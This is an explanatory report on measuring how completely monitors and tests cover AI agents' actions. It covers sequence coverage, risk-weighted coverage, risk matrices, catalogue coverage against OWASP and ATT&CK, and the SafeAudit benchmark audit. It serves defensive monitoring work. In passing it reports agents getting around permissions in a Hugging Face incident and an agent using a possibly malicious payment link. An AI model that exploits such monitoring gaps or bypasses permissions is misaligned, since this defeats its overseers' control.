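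### How fast sequences multiply

Routes and checkpoints concern one action at a time, but an agent can also do harm through a sequence of actions that are each allowed. For example, an agent's job may include reading confidential contracts and emailing suppliers. If it reads a contract and then emails a supplier, it may have leaked the contract. A monitor can recognize the possible leak only if it considers both actions together.

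A simple way to measure coverage of sequences is to count the pairs of actions that a monitor examines together. A session with 40 actions contains 780 pairs. A monitor that judges each action separately covers every action but no pairs. One that keeps the latest ten actions in view covers 315 pairs, or 40%. A monitor that receives only four of the 40 actions covers 10% of the actions but at most six pairs, which is less than 1%. Gaps in action coverage therefore matter much more when the harm comes from a combination of actions.

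Longer sequences quickly become too numerous to list, which is also a problem for path coverage in ordinary code. An agent with ten tools has 100,000 possible sequences of five calls and ten billion of ten calls, if it can repeat tools. These counts ignore the arguments to each call, although deleting a temporary file and deleting a database may use the same tool.

Most of those 100,000 orders make no sense for any real task, so the share that a company has tested is almost meaningless. A useful measure needs a smaller denominator. Researchers have tried estimating how many sequences an agent would really produce, and testing every short combination of actions instead of every long sequence.

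### AgentAssay's five dimensions

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, takes the first approach as part of a framework for testing whether an agent has become worse after a change. The framework measures the coverage of a set of tests in five dimensions:

- Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that the tests use at least once.
- Decision-path coverage is the number of distinct sequences of actions and tools in the test runs, divided by an estimate of how many are possible.
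- State coverage rises with the number of distinct situations the agent reaches, such as different combinations of position in the workflow and stored information.
- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme parameter values, such as zero or an empty list, that the tests try.
- Model coverage is the share of the language models meant to run the agent that the tests include.

The estimate for decision paths comes from ecology, where researchers use the same method to judge how many species they haven't yet seen. If many sequences have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. The formula is

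N ≈ d + f₁² / (2f₂)

where N is the estimated total, d is the number of distinct sequences so far, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose the tests have produced 30 distinct sequences, of which 12 appeared once and six appeared twice. The estimate is 30 + 144/12 = 42, and coverage is 30/42, or 71%.

If the next run produces a new sequence, d becomes 31 and f₁ becomes 13. The estimate rises to about 45 and coverage falls to 69%, even though the tests have now covered more sequences. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can happen with a limited number of runs. The drop is reasonable, since the new sequence is evidence that more remain, but a manager could easily misread the figure as a measure of progress.

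The state measure is harder to interpret. It equals 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states the tests have reached and λ is the number expected for that kind of agent. When the tests have reached the expected number, the measure is 63%. Bhardwaj concedes that λ depends partly on the tests the measure is supposed to assess, because testers need test runs to estimate it.

AgentAssay combines the five figures by multiplying them and taking the fifth root. A low figure reduces this result more than it would reduce an ordinary average. With four dimensions at 90% and one at 10%, the result is 58%, compared with an ordinary average of 74%. A zero in any dimension makes the result zero.

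It is still unknown whether coverage in these five dimensions predicts faults. Bhardwaj proposes that test sets with higher coverage in all dimensions should find at least as many faults, and says the experiments will provide evidence. But the 5,250 runs in that part of the work mainly compare the models' word counts, costs and running times, and don't compare coverage with faults found. In a second set of experiments, every model passed all its tasks, so there were no failures for coverage to predict. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately inserted faults are in preparation. Until they exist, the five dimensions are useful as a list of things testers may have forgotten, but their total shouldn't be used to estimate reliability.

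### Covering short combinations

The second approach relies on a finding about ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analyzes reports of failures and finds that combinations of relatively few conditions caused them. A program may fail only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. Testing every pair of values finds this fault, which testing each value separately can miss.

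According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the work began with medical device failures, each triggered by one to four interacting variables. Later studies covered thousands of failure reports and found that most failures required only one or two variables and none required more than six. Testing pairs of variables is not always enough, however, as studies cited in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* found that it would reveal 50% to 97% of faults.

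If no fault in a program needs more than n conditions to trigger it, and each variable has few possible values, then testing all combinations of n conditions is effectively as good as testing everything. For an agent with ten tools, testers could aim to cover all 100 pairs of consecutive tools. A five-step run contains four such pairs, so 25 well-chosen runs are enough. Covering every group of three consecutive tools takes 334 runs, compared with 100,000 to cover every possible five-step sequence. An agent chooses its own steps, so testers would have to script the runs, much as Toyoda and colleagues did.

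But Kuhn and colleagues limit their claim to programs whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events, and agents may well not meet that condition. Their evidence concerns values that are present at the same time, such as an altitude and a volume. The harm an agent does may depend on what it did earlier, in what order, and what it learned in between. No comparable collection of agent incidents shows how many actions a harmful sequence usually needs. If it needed six, an agent with ten tools would have a million possible sequences to cover, and the approach would save little.

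A monitor may need fewer actions to recognize harm than an agent needs to cause it. The break-in at Hugging Face took many steps, but one agent's reasoning about a leaked credential would have been enough to alert a competent reader. Short combinations of actions could therefore be enough to test a monitor, even if testing an agent requires longer ones. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by shortening the records of known incidents until a monitor no longer flags them.

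### Tests of the software around the model

The harness contains many of the rules that determine which actions an agent may take. It is ordinary code, so the usual measures of test coverage apply. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agent systems, focusing on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that interprets a tool request and decides whether to run the tool.

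On average, the tests executed 44% of the lines in this code and killed 34% of the mutants that the researchers planted there, but projects differed widely. Tests for Kimi Code, a programming agent, executed 93% of these lines and killed 71% of the mutants, while those for RD-Agent, a research agent, executed 5% and killed 4%.

Xiong and colleagues also randomly sampled 700 decisions from this code. A decision is a point where the program branches depending on something derived from the model's output. They counted a decision as fully covered if the tests had produced every outcome. The table gives the results overall and for four of the categories.

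| Type of decision | Decisions in the sample | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 26% |
| Policy guards | 30 | 50% |
| Handling of tool actions | 165 | 38% |
| Error recovery | 51 | 18% |
| Coordination of agents and steps | 98 | 14% |

For half of the 700, the tests had never reached the decision at all.

A policy guard checks whether a rule permits an action, so it resembles a small monitor inside the harness. The tests fully covered 15 of the 30 guards, the highest share for any kind of decision rule in the study. With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be between a third and two thirds. For each of the other 15 guards, the tests left at least one outcome untried. A team might know that its agent proceeds when the guard returns "yes" without having confirmed that it stops when the guard returns "no".

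Even full coverage of a guard is weaker evidence than it seems. Xiong and colleagues suggest that guards are easy to cover because a test can replace the real policy with a stand-in set to return yes or no. Such a test shows that the harness acts on the answer it receives, but not that the real policy would have returned the right one.

In agent software, decisions that depend on earlier events are tested the least. To test how a harness coordinates several agents or recovers from an error, a developer must first recreate the steps that led to that situation. A list of single actions also gives the least guidance about these decisions.

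Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests for this code and compared it with the best existing test generators. Its tests raised line coverage by 76% more than the best competitor's did. When the tools were given the locations of 250 real bugs that developers had since fixed, the new tool's tests detected 43 and the competitors' detected two. Coverage was a correct guide to which tool was better, but not to how much better. This is probably because the new tool builds realistic situations, with the data and earlier steps that the code expects, which coverage measures only indirectly.

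The tool also found 88 bugs that nobody had reported. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The harness was supposed to remove passwords and similar secrets from its saved history, but it did so only for plain text and missed text in a list inside another list. The removal code existed and ran, and a design coverage score would have counted the danger as covered. The developers have since fixed the bug.

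### Busy routes and unused ones

Working through a list of routes prompts a company to ask about activity that its figures omit. One of guardscope's 15 routes is delegation to another agent. For most placements, whether the monitor checks this route depends on how the company has set up the second agent. Asking about that setup could have revealed the gap in Anthropic's monitoring of subagents before any subagent had made a call, whereas a count could have revealed it only afterwards.

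Route coverage doesn't measure how much agents use each route. Suppose a company's agents have five routes and the monitor checks four of them. Route coverage is 80% whether the fifth route carries 90% of all actions or 0.1%, but the monitor examines only 10% of actions in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

Weighting routes by traffic would not make coverage reflect risk, because a route with 0.1% of the actions might be the one used for payments. Similarly, sequence coverage counts a combination that occurs once a year as much as one that occurs every minute, and either could be more dangerous.

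A company can avoid part of the problem by publishing the list itself, with each route's traffic and whether the monitor checks it. Unmonitored routes with heavy traffic need a monitor soon, but the company can often close a route that no agent uses instead of monitoring it.

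## Risk-weighted coverage and where the weights come from

Weighting actions by expected harm lets one payment count for more than a hundred file reads. Risk-weighted coverage is the sum of the harm weights of the examined actions divided by the sum of all the harm weights:

C_risk = Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of action j, and mⱼ is 1 if the monitor examined that action and 0 if it didn't. The main difficulty is getting the weights right. If they are right, the share of the harm that remains is at least 1 − C_risk.

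### One deployment, three coverage figures

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions in a month. The expected harm is what the company would lose on average if it had no monitor.

| Type of action | Number | Expected harm, total | Expected harm, each | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 80,000 | $80 | $0.001 | Yes |
| Edits | 18,000 | $180 | $0.01 | Yes |
| Transfers of money | 1,900 | $380 | $0.20 | Yes |
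| Permission changes | 100 | $360 | $3.60 | No |

The monitor examines 99,900 of the 100,000 actions, so count-based coverage is 99.9%. The agents' actions take effect through six routes. The permission changes use two of them, so path-based coverage is four out of six, or 67%. Risk-weighted coverage is $640 out of $1,000, or 64%.

The last two figures are close by coincidence. If the permission changes used one route instead of two, path-based coverage would be 80%, and risk-weighted coverage would still be 64%.

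The unexamined 0.1% of actions account for $360 of harm a month, while a manager who knew only the count might expect them to account for 0.1% of the harm, or $1.

### How danger and coverage are related

A short formula connects the two figures. Divide the top and bottom of C_risk by the number of actions. The bottom becomes the mean weight, w̄, and the top becomes the mean of w times m. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The mean of m is count-based coverage, so

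C_risk = C_count + cov(w, m) / w̄

In the example, the mean weight is $0.01 and the covariance is 0.0064 − 0.01 × 0.999, or −0.00359. Dividing the covariance by the mean weight gives −0.359, and adding that to the unweighted coverage of 0.999 gives a risk-weighted coverage of 0.64.

The covariance is negative when the monitor tends to miss the more dangerous actions and positive when it tends to examine them. The two figures agree only when the covariance is zero, meaning that an action's danger is unrelated to whether the monitor examines it. This is nearly true of a monitor that examines a random tenth of all actions, which has coverage of about 10% by both measures. Most real monitors don't choose actions at random. If the company had monitored only transfers and permission changes, it would have examined 2% of the actions, but those actions account for 74% of the expected harm, a larger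 share than the monitor with 99.9% coverage covers.

Equivalently, the unexamined share of the harm is the unexamined share of the actions times how dangerous those actions are relative to the average. Here the permission changes are 360 times as dangerous as the average action, so the unexamined share of the harm is 360 × 0.1%, or 36%. If a company reports 99.9% coverage, its risk-weighted coverage is below 90% only if the missing actions are more than 100 times as dangerous as the average. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident found differences of this size between the same model with and without its usual safeguards.

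### Risky or not

The simplest weighting gives every risky action a weight of 1 and every other action a weight of 0. Solozobov uses it in a release gate, an automatic check that can stop a team from releasing software. The gate blocks the release if the record lacks a numerical score from an identified monitor for any turn in which the agent used a risky tool.

The gate therefore blocks the hypothetical payment run in which the monitor scored one of three risky turns, even though the record names the monitor.

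A benchmark that Solozobov cites supports his warning that "coverage is not accuracy". A monitor built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 caught 94.9% of one set of attacks but 60.3% of a harder set. A gate that checks only whether a score exists would have treated both sets alike.

The result also depends on which tools count as risky. By default the gate includes every turn that uses a tool, but the team can supply a shorter list. Different lists give the invented company very different figures:

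| Actions listed as risky | Coverage |
|---|---|
| All four types | 99.9% |
| Edits, transfers and permission changes | 99.5% |
| Transfers and permission changes | 95% |
| Permission changes | 0% |
| Transfers | 100% |

The gate is less sensitive than the percentage. It would block the first four rows because each list includes the permission changes, and the monitor examined none of them. The team only needs to know that a permission change belongs on the list, not how dangerous it is.

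### Weights from use

Software testers began weighting their work long before anyone monitored AI agents. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) proposed dividing development effort according to how people use a program. An operational profile lists every operation in a program and the probability of each.

Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives the usage profile of a call-forwarding service adapted from a project at AT&T. Fax calls have a probability of 0.15, so they get 15% of the test cases. Recovery from a hardware failure has a probability of 0.000001, so if testers divided 500 test cases strictly by use, it would get 0.0005 of a case and nobody would test it. Musa therefore combines the profile with information about which operations are critical.

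*More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, also by Musa and published by StickyMinds, says the numbers needed to estimate use often already exist in records of an earlier release or in the product's business case. Musa argues that even a profile with errors is far better than none.

Miranda and Bertolino (2016), in *Does code coverage provide a good stopping rule*, tested whether weighting coverage by use makes it a better predictor. They created 500 operational profiles for each of three command-line programs, grep, gzip and sed. For every profile, they sorted the code into three equal groups by how often it ran and gave each group three times the weight of the group below it. They then compared both weighted and ordinary coverage with the probability that the next test drawn from the profile would pass.

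| Kind of coverage | τ, ordinary | τ, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Statement | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Function | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The improvement is real but small, and some of it probably comes from the study's design, since the outcome was also weighted by use. The weights raised average branch coverage from 31% to 87% but changed its value as a predictor much less. Miranda and Bertolino also say that testing by operational profile can be a good strategy "when safety is not an issue", a condition that makes it harder to justify using the strategy for monitors.

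Weighting by use adds nothing to a monitor's count of real actions, because the count already reflects how often each tool is used. A tool that accounts for 15% of an agent's actions makes up 15% of the monitor's denominator, whereas statement coverage counts each line once, however often it runs. The count still lacks the other half of Musa's method, which is information about which operations are critical.

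### What incident records can supply

Past incidents are the most direct evidence of harm. If a company knows the total cost of the transfers that went wrong, it can divide that by the number of transfers to get a weight. This works for common actions that occasionally cause moderate damage.

Estimating weights from past incidents works badly for rare harms. Suppose the company has made 1,200 permission changes in a year without any known harm. By a standard statistical rule, an event that hasn't happened in n independent trials could still have a probability as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 0.25% for 1,200 changes. If a harmful change would cost $10,000, the expected harm is between $0 and $25 per change. If the other weights are right, risk-weighted coverage could then be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

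Monitoring also biases the record. An incident enters the record only if somebody notices it, and people are less likely to notice harm from actions that no monitor examines. Unmonitored actions may therefore look safe and receive low weights, which raises the coverage figure used to justify leaving them unmonitored. The bias is smaller for losses that customers or banks report.

### Expert scores and Cox's critique

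When there are no records, companies usually ask experts to score each danger. The experts commonly use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to interpret the categories.

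His most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than a random guess when hazards become less frequent as they become more severe. For example, suppose frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 has one high rating, so the matrix rates it medium, although its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 has two low ratings, so the matrix rates it low, although its risk is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low.

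Agents' actions often follow this pattern. Reads are common and mostly harmless, while permission changes are rare and can be disastrous.

Using severity scores as weights also distorts coverage. Suppose experts rate the four types of action in the invented deployment as 1 for reads, 2 for edits, 3 for transfers and 5 for permission changes. If the company multiplies the number of actions of each type by these scores, coverage comes to 99.6%. The weighted figure barely differs from the unweighted one because the scores count a permission change as five times as bad as a read, when it is 3,600 times as bad.

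A scale on which each step means ten times more harm fits the differences in harm much better, but it makes coverage very sensitive to a one-step change in a rating. Rating permission changes at level 5 instead of level 4 lowers coverage from 82% to 31%.

The US Army matrix reproduced in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) has the same compression. Its scores run from 1.0, for a negligible event that almost never happens, to only 4.4, for an almost certain catastrophe. Wall adds that people tend to treat probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero, which is a problem for scoring rare actions. He would rather have experts help build a quantitative model of how damage arises than ask them for the scores directly.

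Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept Cox's mathematics but dispute how much it matters. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. Even so, the matrix ranked the infections correctly, with every medium risk larger than every low one. But the low category was very broad, covering risks from 0.003 to 3.

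The reversal appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added four artificial infections generated from a curve fitted to their data. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as medium and a real virus with a risk of 3 as low. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. Their matrix used tenfold steps, which probably helped avoid reversals among the real infections, and they had frequency data, which a company with a new kind of agent usually lacks.

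Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, objects that critics judge a poorly defined matrix in isolation from the inputs people use with it. This is a fair defence of meetings in which experts discuss a hazard and argue about where it belongs. It helps less once somebody turns the ratings into a percentage, because the percentage leaves out the discussion. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices for a more modest purpose, to give managers a quick view of the most significant issues.

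The way risks are presented matters. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports randomized experiments with 2,699 people in which matrices were not always better than plain text. A leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre describes studies in which people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. A security team using a coloured chart could easily move a small gap from amber to green before reducing a much larger one that would stay red.

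### Permissions and reversibility

Permissions limit what an agent can do, so evaluators can use them to set weights without any history of incidents. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it. An engineer can look up these limits in the system's settings, so the weights depend less on opinion than expert scores do.

Charnock and colleagues similarly propose that evaluators check how much of the consequential traffic is monitored, including activity that involves sensitive data, production systems, model weights or training infrastructure. This is in effect a risky-or-not weighting based on which resources an agent can reach.

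But permissions show the worst an agent could do, and expected harm also depends on how likely the agent is to do it. Companies often give agents broader permissions than they need. If every agent has administrator rights, every action gets the same weight, and risk-weighted coverage equals count-based coverage. Permissions are also a poor guide to the harm an agent could do if it finds a way around them, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

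It is useful to adjust the weights for reversibility because an action that is easy to undo usually does less harm. Claude Code's auto mode relies on this when it lets edits inside a project run without a check. However, an action is reversible only if somebody notices the problem in time. If a deleted database has a backup that is kept for 30 days, nobody can restore it on day 31. If people depend on the monitor to alert them to the deletion, the company can't give the deletion a low weight because it is reversible and then use that weight to justify not monitoring it. The weight should reflect the harm expected without the monitor.

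Undoing an action may also leave its consequences in place. An administrator can reverse a permission change in seconds, but can't undo any copying of files that happened while the change was in effect. Ease of reversal alone therefore doesn't justify giving permission changes a low weight.

### Harm from a combination of actions

Each weight applies to a single action, but some harm arises only from several actions together. An agent might give a new account permission to receive money and then transfer money to it. Neither action does damage alone, so there is no obvious way to divide the harm between them.

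The choice can change coverage a lot, even when the monitor and the $1,000 total stay the same. Suppose $300 of the $360 attributed to permission changes comes from this combination, and the company monitors transfers but not permission changes. Coverage is 64% if the company assigns the $300 to permission changes, 79% if it splits the amount equally, and 94% if it assigns all of it to transfers.

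The most informative figure depends on what the monitor needs to recognize the harm. If the transfer looks suspicious by itself, examining it may be enough, and 94% is reasonable. If it looks like any other payment to an approved account, the monitor needs the permission change too, and 64% is more accurate. A better method is to give the combination of permission change and transfer its own weight, and count it as examined only if the monitor received enough of it to recognize the danger, although the company can do this only for combinations someone has thought of.

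One action can also make another safer. Deleting a folder is much less harmful if the agent has just made a backup, so adding up the separate weights can overstate the risk as well as understate it.

### Rare extreme losses

An expected value doesn't distinguish a small regular loss from a tiny chance of ruin. The $360 a month for permission changes could be a loss of about that much every month, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing $360,000. Risk-weighted coverage is 64% in both cases, although only the second might bankrupt the company.

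The second case is also much harder to detect in advance. If the chance of a loss is one in a thousand each month, there is an 89% probability that ten years of records contain no loss. Most companies in this position would conclude from experience that permission changes are safe, while a few would suffer a very expensive loss.

Scoring cases for risk can help direct attention to the few dangerous ones. In a study of self-driving cars, *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) scored 1,000 driving frames for risk. Of these, 634 scored zero and only 20 scored 0.43 or higher. Of the 200 highest-scoring frames, 83% showed small pedestrians and 12.5% showed crowded scenes, compared with 23.5% and 2% in a random selection.

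Glare was different. Only three of the 1,000 frames had it. A selection based on human rules of thumb included all three, while the selection by risk score included none. Hüger explains that selection can't add many examples of a condition that is rare in the pool, but this doesn't explain why the three available frames were left out. They probably scored low on everything else. If the scores underrate a danger, selecting by score can leave out more examples of it than random sampling would.

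A company can list the actions that could cause a loss it could not survive and require the monitor to examine every one of them, as Solozobov's gate does for risky tools. Averaging is the wrong approach for these actions because examined reads and edits can offset a missed permission change.

### Weights set by the team being judged

In Solozobov's gate, the team whose release is at stake owns the list of risky tools. When he narrows the list in the payment run to the two tools that change something, coverage falls from 0.333 to 0, because the only turn the monitor scored used neither of them. A team that wanted to pass could instead keep only the tool used in that turn, which would raise coverage to 1.0 and open the gate.

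Numerical weights offer the same opportunity, but it is harder to see. The invented company could raise its coverage from 64% to 94.7% by lowering its estimate of the average cost of a permission change from $3.60 to $0.36. Connecting the monitor to the two missing routes would raise coverage to 100%, but that takes engineering work, while changing the estimate takes a minute. The team could change it without being dishonest, because there is so little evidence about permission changes that both estimates may be defensible, and the team has a reason to find the lower one more convincing.

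The company can make this harder by fixing the weights before anyone measures coverage and by having people outside the team set them. When the weights change, it should recalculate earlier figures with the new weights, so that a revised estimate doesn't look like better monitoring. Publishing the count for each type of action next to the weights also lets readers substitute weights of their own.

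### When to give a range or a ranking

A tenfold error is quite possible for a rare action with no incident record. The table shows what the company's true risk-weighted coverage would be if one of its four estimates were wrong by that much and the others were right.

| Estimate that is wrong | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 61.2% | 79.1% |
| Edits | 57.0% | 86.3% |
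| Transfers | 45.3% | 91.9% |
| Permission changes | 94.7% | 15.1% |

With this much uncertainty, "64%" is misleading by itself, so the company should report a range of roughly 15% to 95%. It can use the range to decide which estimate to improve first. The permission changes matter most because they make up the entire unexamined part.

The transfers row shows that if transfers are ten times as harmful as the company thought, coverage rises to 91.9%, even though the expected harm from unexamined actions is still $360 and the total has more than quadrupled. Coverage can therefore improve because the monitored work has become more dangerous. Reporting the unexamined harm in dollars as well, here $36 to $3,600 a month, avoids this confusion.

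A single coverage figure is sometimes good enough. If the company monitored everything except 100 of the reads, coverage would still be about 99% even if those reads were a hundred times as harmful as estimated, so there would be little point in arguing over the weights.

A company deciding where to install its next monitor may only need to rank its gaps. Suppose it finds another gap, a calendar tool with an expected harm of $1 to $10 a month. The permission changes come first under every estimate in the two ranges, even though nobody knows the coverage figure to within 50 percentage points. If a third gap has a range of $20 to $500, that range overlaps with the one for permission changes, so the order of the two is uncertain. The company could then collect better evidence about both, or start with whichever is cheaper to close.

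## Coverage of a list of known dangers

Many organizations check their defences against a published list of dangers so that they don't have to set weights. Catalogue coverage is the share of entries on that list that have a test or detection rule. An organization can compute it before an agent has done anything, because the calculation requires no logs, incident records or estimates of harm.

In December 2025, the security non-profit OWASP published a list of ten risks for AI agents, including tool misuse, poisoned memory, rogue agents and goal hijacking, in which someone manipulates what the agent is trying to do. Four months later, Microsoft (2026) announced an open-source toolkit for governing agents and called it the first to address all ten. A table in Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE* marks every risk as "Covered", which makes the toolkit's catalogue coverage 100%. For most of the risks,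 the table names a single software component as the reason.

### What a tick means

One rule is enough to mark a whole category as covered. Microsoft's example for goal hijacking is an agent with read-only permission that tries to delete a database and is refused. But in the incident that OWASP (2025) gives for this risk, hidden instructions made AI assistants leak data, which an agent can do without deleting anything. Microsoft's toolkit has other controls that may stop a leak, but the table would show the same tick without them. Microsoft advises operators to add further layers of defence.

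Suppose each of ten categories includes eight ways of doing harm, and a team has one rule per category, each covering one way. The rules cover 100% of the categories but only 10 of the 80 ways, or 12.5%. If the team writes seven more rules to complete one category, the rules cover 17 of the 80 ways, but catalogue coverage is still 100%.

A danger missing from the list can't lower the score. If an eleventh category exists but nobody has listed it, coverage stays at 100%. When OWASP adds it, coverage drops to 91%, even though the defences haven't changed. Lists like these tend to lag behind events. OWASP says it designed its entries in response to past incidents, and MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods, only after repeated verification.

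Broad categories leave out fewer dangers than narrow ones, but a tick against a broad category is less informative about the defences. "Rogue agents", for example, could include almost any misbehaviour, but a switch that shuts an agent down may be enough for a tick.

### Three products with similar coverage

Computer security has the longest experience with this kind of figure. Companies compare security products by the share of ATT&CK techniques each one detects. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, and examined whether companies are right to trust the figure.

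ATT&CK has three levels. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as stealing data. A technique is a general method of achieving that goal, and a procedure is a specific, observed set of actions. Coverage figures are counts of techniques, even though detection rules detect procedures.

The researchers collected the October 2022 rules of three commercial products that monitor individual computers for signs of attack. The products' makers label each rule with the techniques it is meant to detect. The researchers counted a technique as covered if at least one rule had its label.

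| Product | Rules | Techniques covered, out of 191 | Coverage | Coverage with high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores available |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column leaves out rules that their makers scored as low or medium risk. The risk score combines the possible damage with the likelihood that an alert is real. Analysts usually handle alerts from these rules last, if at all, so about half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage depends on alerts that may get no timely response.

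Coverage also doesn't measure how much work went into detecting each technique. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while 10% to 13% of techniques in each product had only one rule.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions to find out why. For 21 techniques, the available detection methods don't work well. One of these is searching the victim's own website for information, which looks much like an ordinary visit, so a rule for it would mostly produce false alarms. Others take place on social media or on equipment that these products don't watch. A maker that aimed for 100% would have to add many bad rules, so Virkud and colleagues don't treat the missing 45% to 52% as negligence.

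The most damaging finding is that different products often label the same threat differently. The researchers identified 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a known software flaw, that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared even one technique label. In one case, Splunk and Elastic had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a network tool, but Splunk labelled the activity as stealing data and Elastic labelled it as communicating with a computer under the attacker's control.

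Each maker's choice was reasonable, but as a result two products can detect the same behaviour and get credit for different techniques. Products also sometimes cover the same technique with rules that detect different procedures. A company that bought all three products would raise its coverage to 138 of 191 techniques, or 72%, but that figure doesn't show how much of the increase is new detection and how much is different labelling.

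Virkud and colleagues read rules and ran no attacks, so their study doesn't show which product detects more. Only nine threats appeared by name in all three products, but the researchers warn against treating this as a weakness, since a general rule may detect a threat that it doesn't name. MITRE staff told them that inconsistent labels may not be a problem, and one thought the variety could be useful. That is plausible when an analyst uses a label to understand an alert, but it doesn't defend the coverage percentage well, because the percentage depends on labels meaning the same thing everywhere.

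MITRE's guidelines warn users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique, but a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

### An audit of agent safety tests

Developers of AI agents have lists of their own, in the form of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, asked how much unsafe behaviour remains possible after an agent has learned everything a benchmark can teach it. Their tool, SafeAudit, works in four steps:

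1. A language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and lists realistic chains of tool calls, along with the point at which each could go wrong. In the main experiment it produces 25 such patterns.
2. The model turns each pattern into 20 concrete tasks with different users and settings, for a total of 500.
3. For every case in the existing benchmark, a model writes a rule beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" that would prevent the failure. An algorithm repeatedly picks the rule that makes the most remaining cases safe, and people then remove duplicates. This left 12 rules for one set of email tasks.
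4. The researchers add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and rerun the 500 tasks. Whenever a judge, also a language model, rates the agent's behaviour on a task as safe, they remove that task.

The uncovered rate is the share of generated tasks that are still unsafe after the last rule. In the email environment, the rate was 56.4% (282 of 500 tasks) when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

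In one unsafe case that SafeAudit uncovered, the agent had to reply to an emailed invoice and use the payment link in that email. It replied to the right email but took the link from a separate forwarded message that may have been malicious. The existing benchmark had no case of this kind.

The researchers audited three benchmarks, with four environments in each. The table gives the lowest and highest uncovered rates among the four.

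| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 51.8–69.6% | 52.2–63.2% | 11.0–27.8% |
| AgentHarm | 12.8–18.6% | 6.4–10.4% | 12.2–19.6% |
| ToolSafety | 41.6–78.0% | 5.6–30.2% | 10.2–34.6% |

Chen, Yan and colleagues summarize the result by saying that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour is left uncovered. That fairly describes the average, but every figure for AgentHarm is below 20%.

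The uncovered rate depends heavily on the agent. In five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, it was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. A stronger model can apply a rule to situations that the rule doesn't mention, and it may handle many tasks safely without any rule. The rate therefore reflects both the benchmark and the agent, and it could be quite different for today's agents.

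The researchers also tested whether more cases reveal more gaps. They took the first 10 tasks from a pool of 1,000, then the first 20, and so on up to 100. In both environments, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. They interpret this as progress towards broader coverage of possible unsafe behaviour. But the uncovered rate is a share, so it levels off once new tasks resemble the earlier ones, even if whole kinds of danger are still missing. Counting the new kinds of failure at each step would be more informative.

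### What the audit's denominator leaves out

The uncovered rate is calculated only over tasks that a language model generated, so it doesn't account for dangers missing from those tasks. The model also had instructions to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, which raises the rate by design. A rate of 56% therefore doesn't mean that the benchmark misses 56% of the dangers an email agent meets in practice.

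In SafeAudit's own comparisons, the uncovered rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. For health tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the same benchmark had an uncovered rate of 69.6% with SafeAudit's tasks, 20.2% when a model simply listed ways the agent might fail, and 21.8% when the tasks came from a fixed set of risk categories.

Some features of the method lower the rate instead. An agent whose behaviour varies gets another chance to pass with each rerun. If it fails a task 90% of the time regardless of its instructions, the task has only a 28% chance of remaining after 12 reruns. The generated chains are also only three to five tool calls long, so the audit largely leaves out harm that an agent could do over hours of work.

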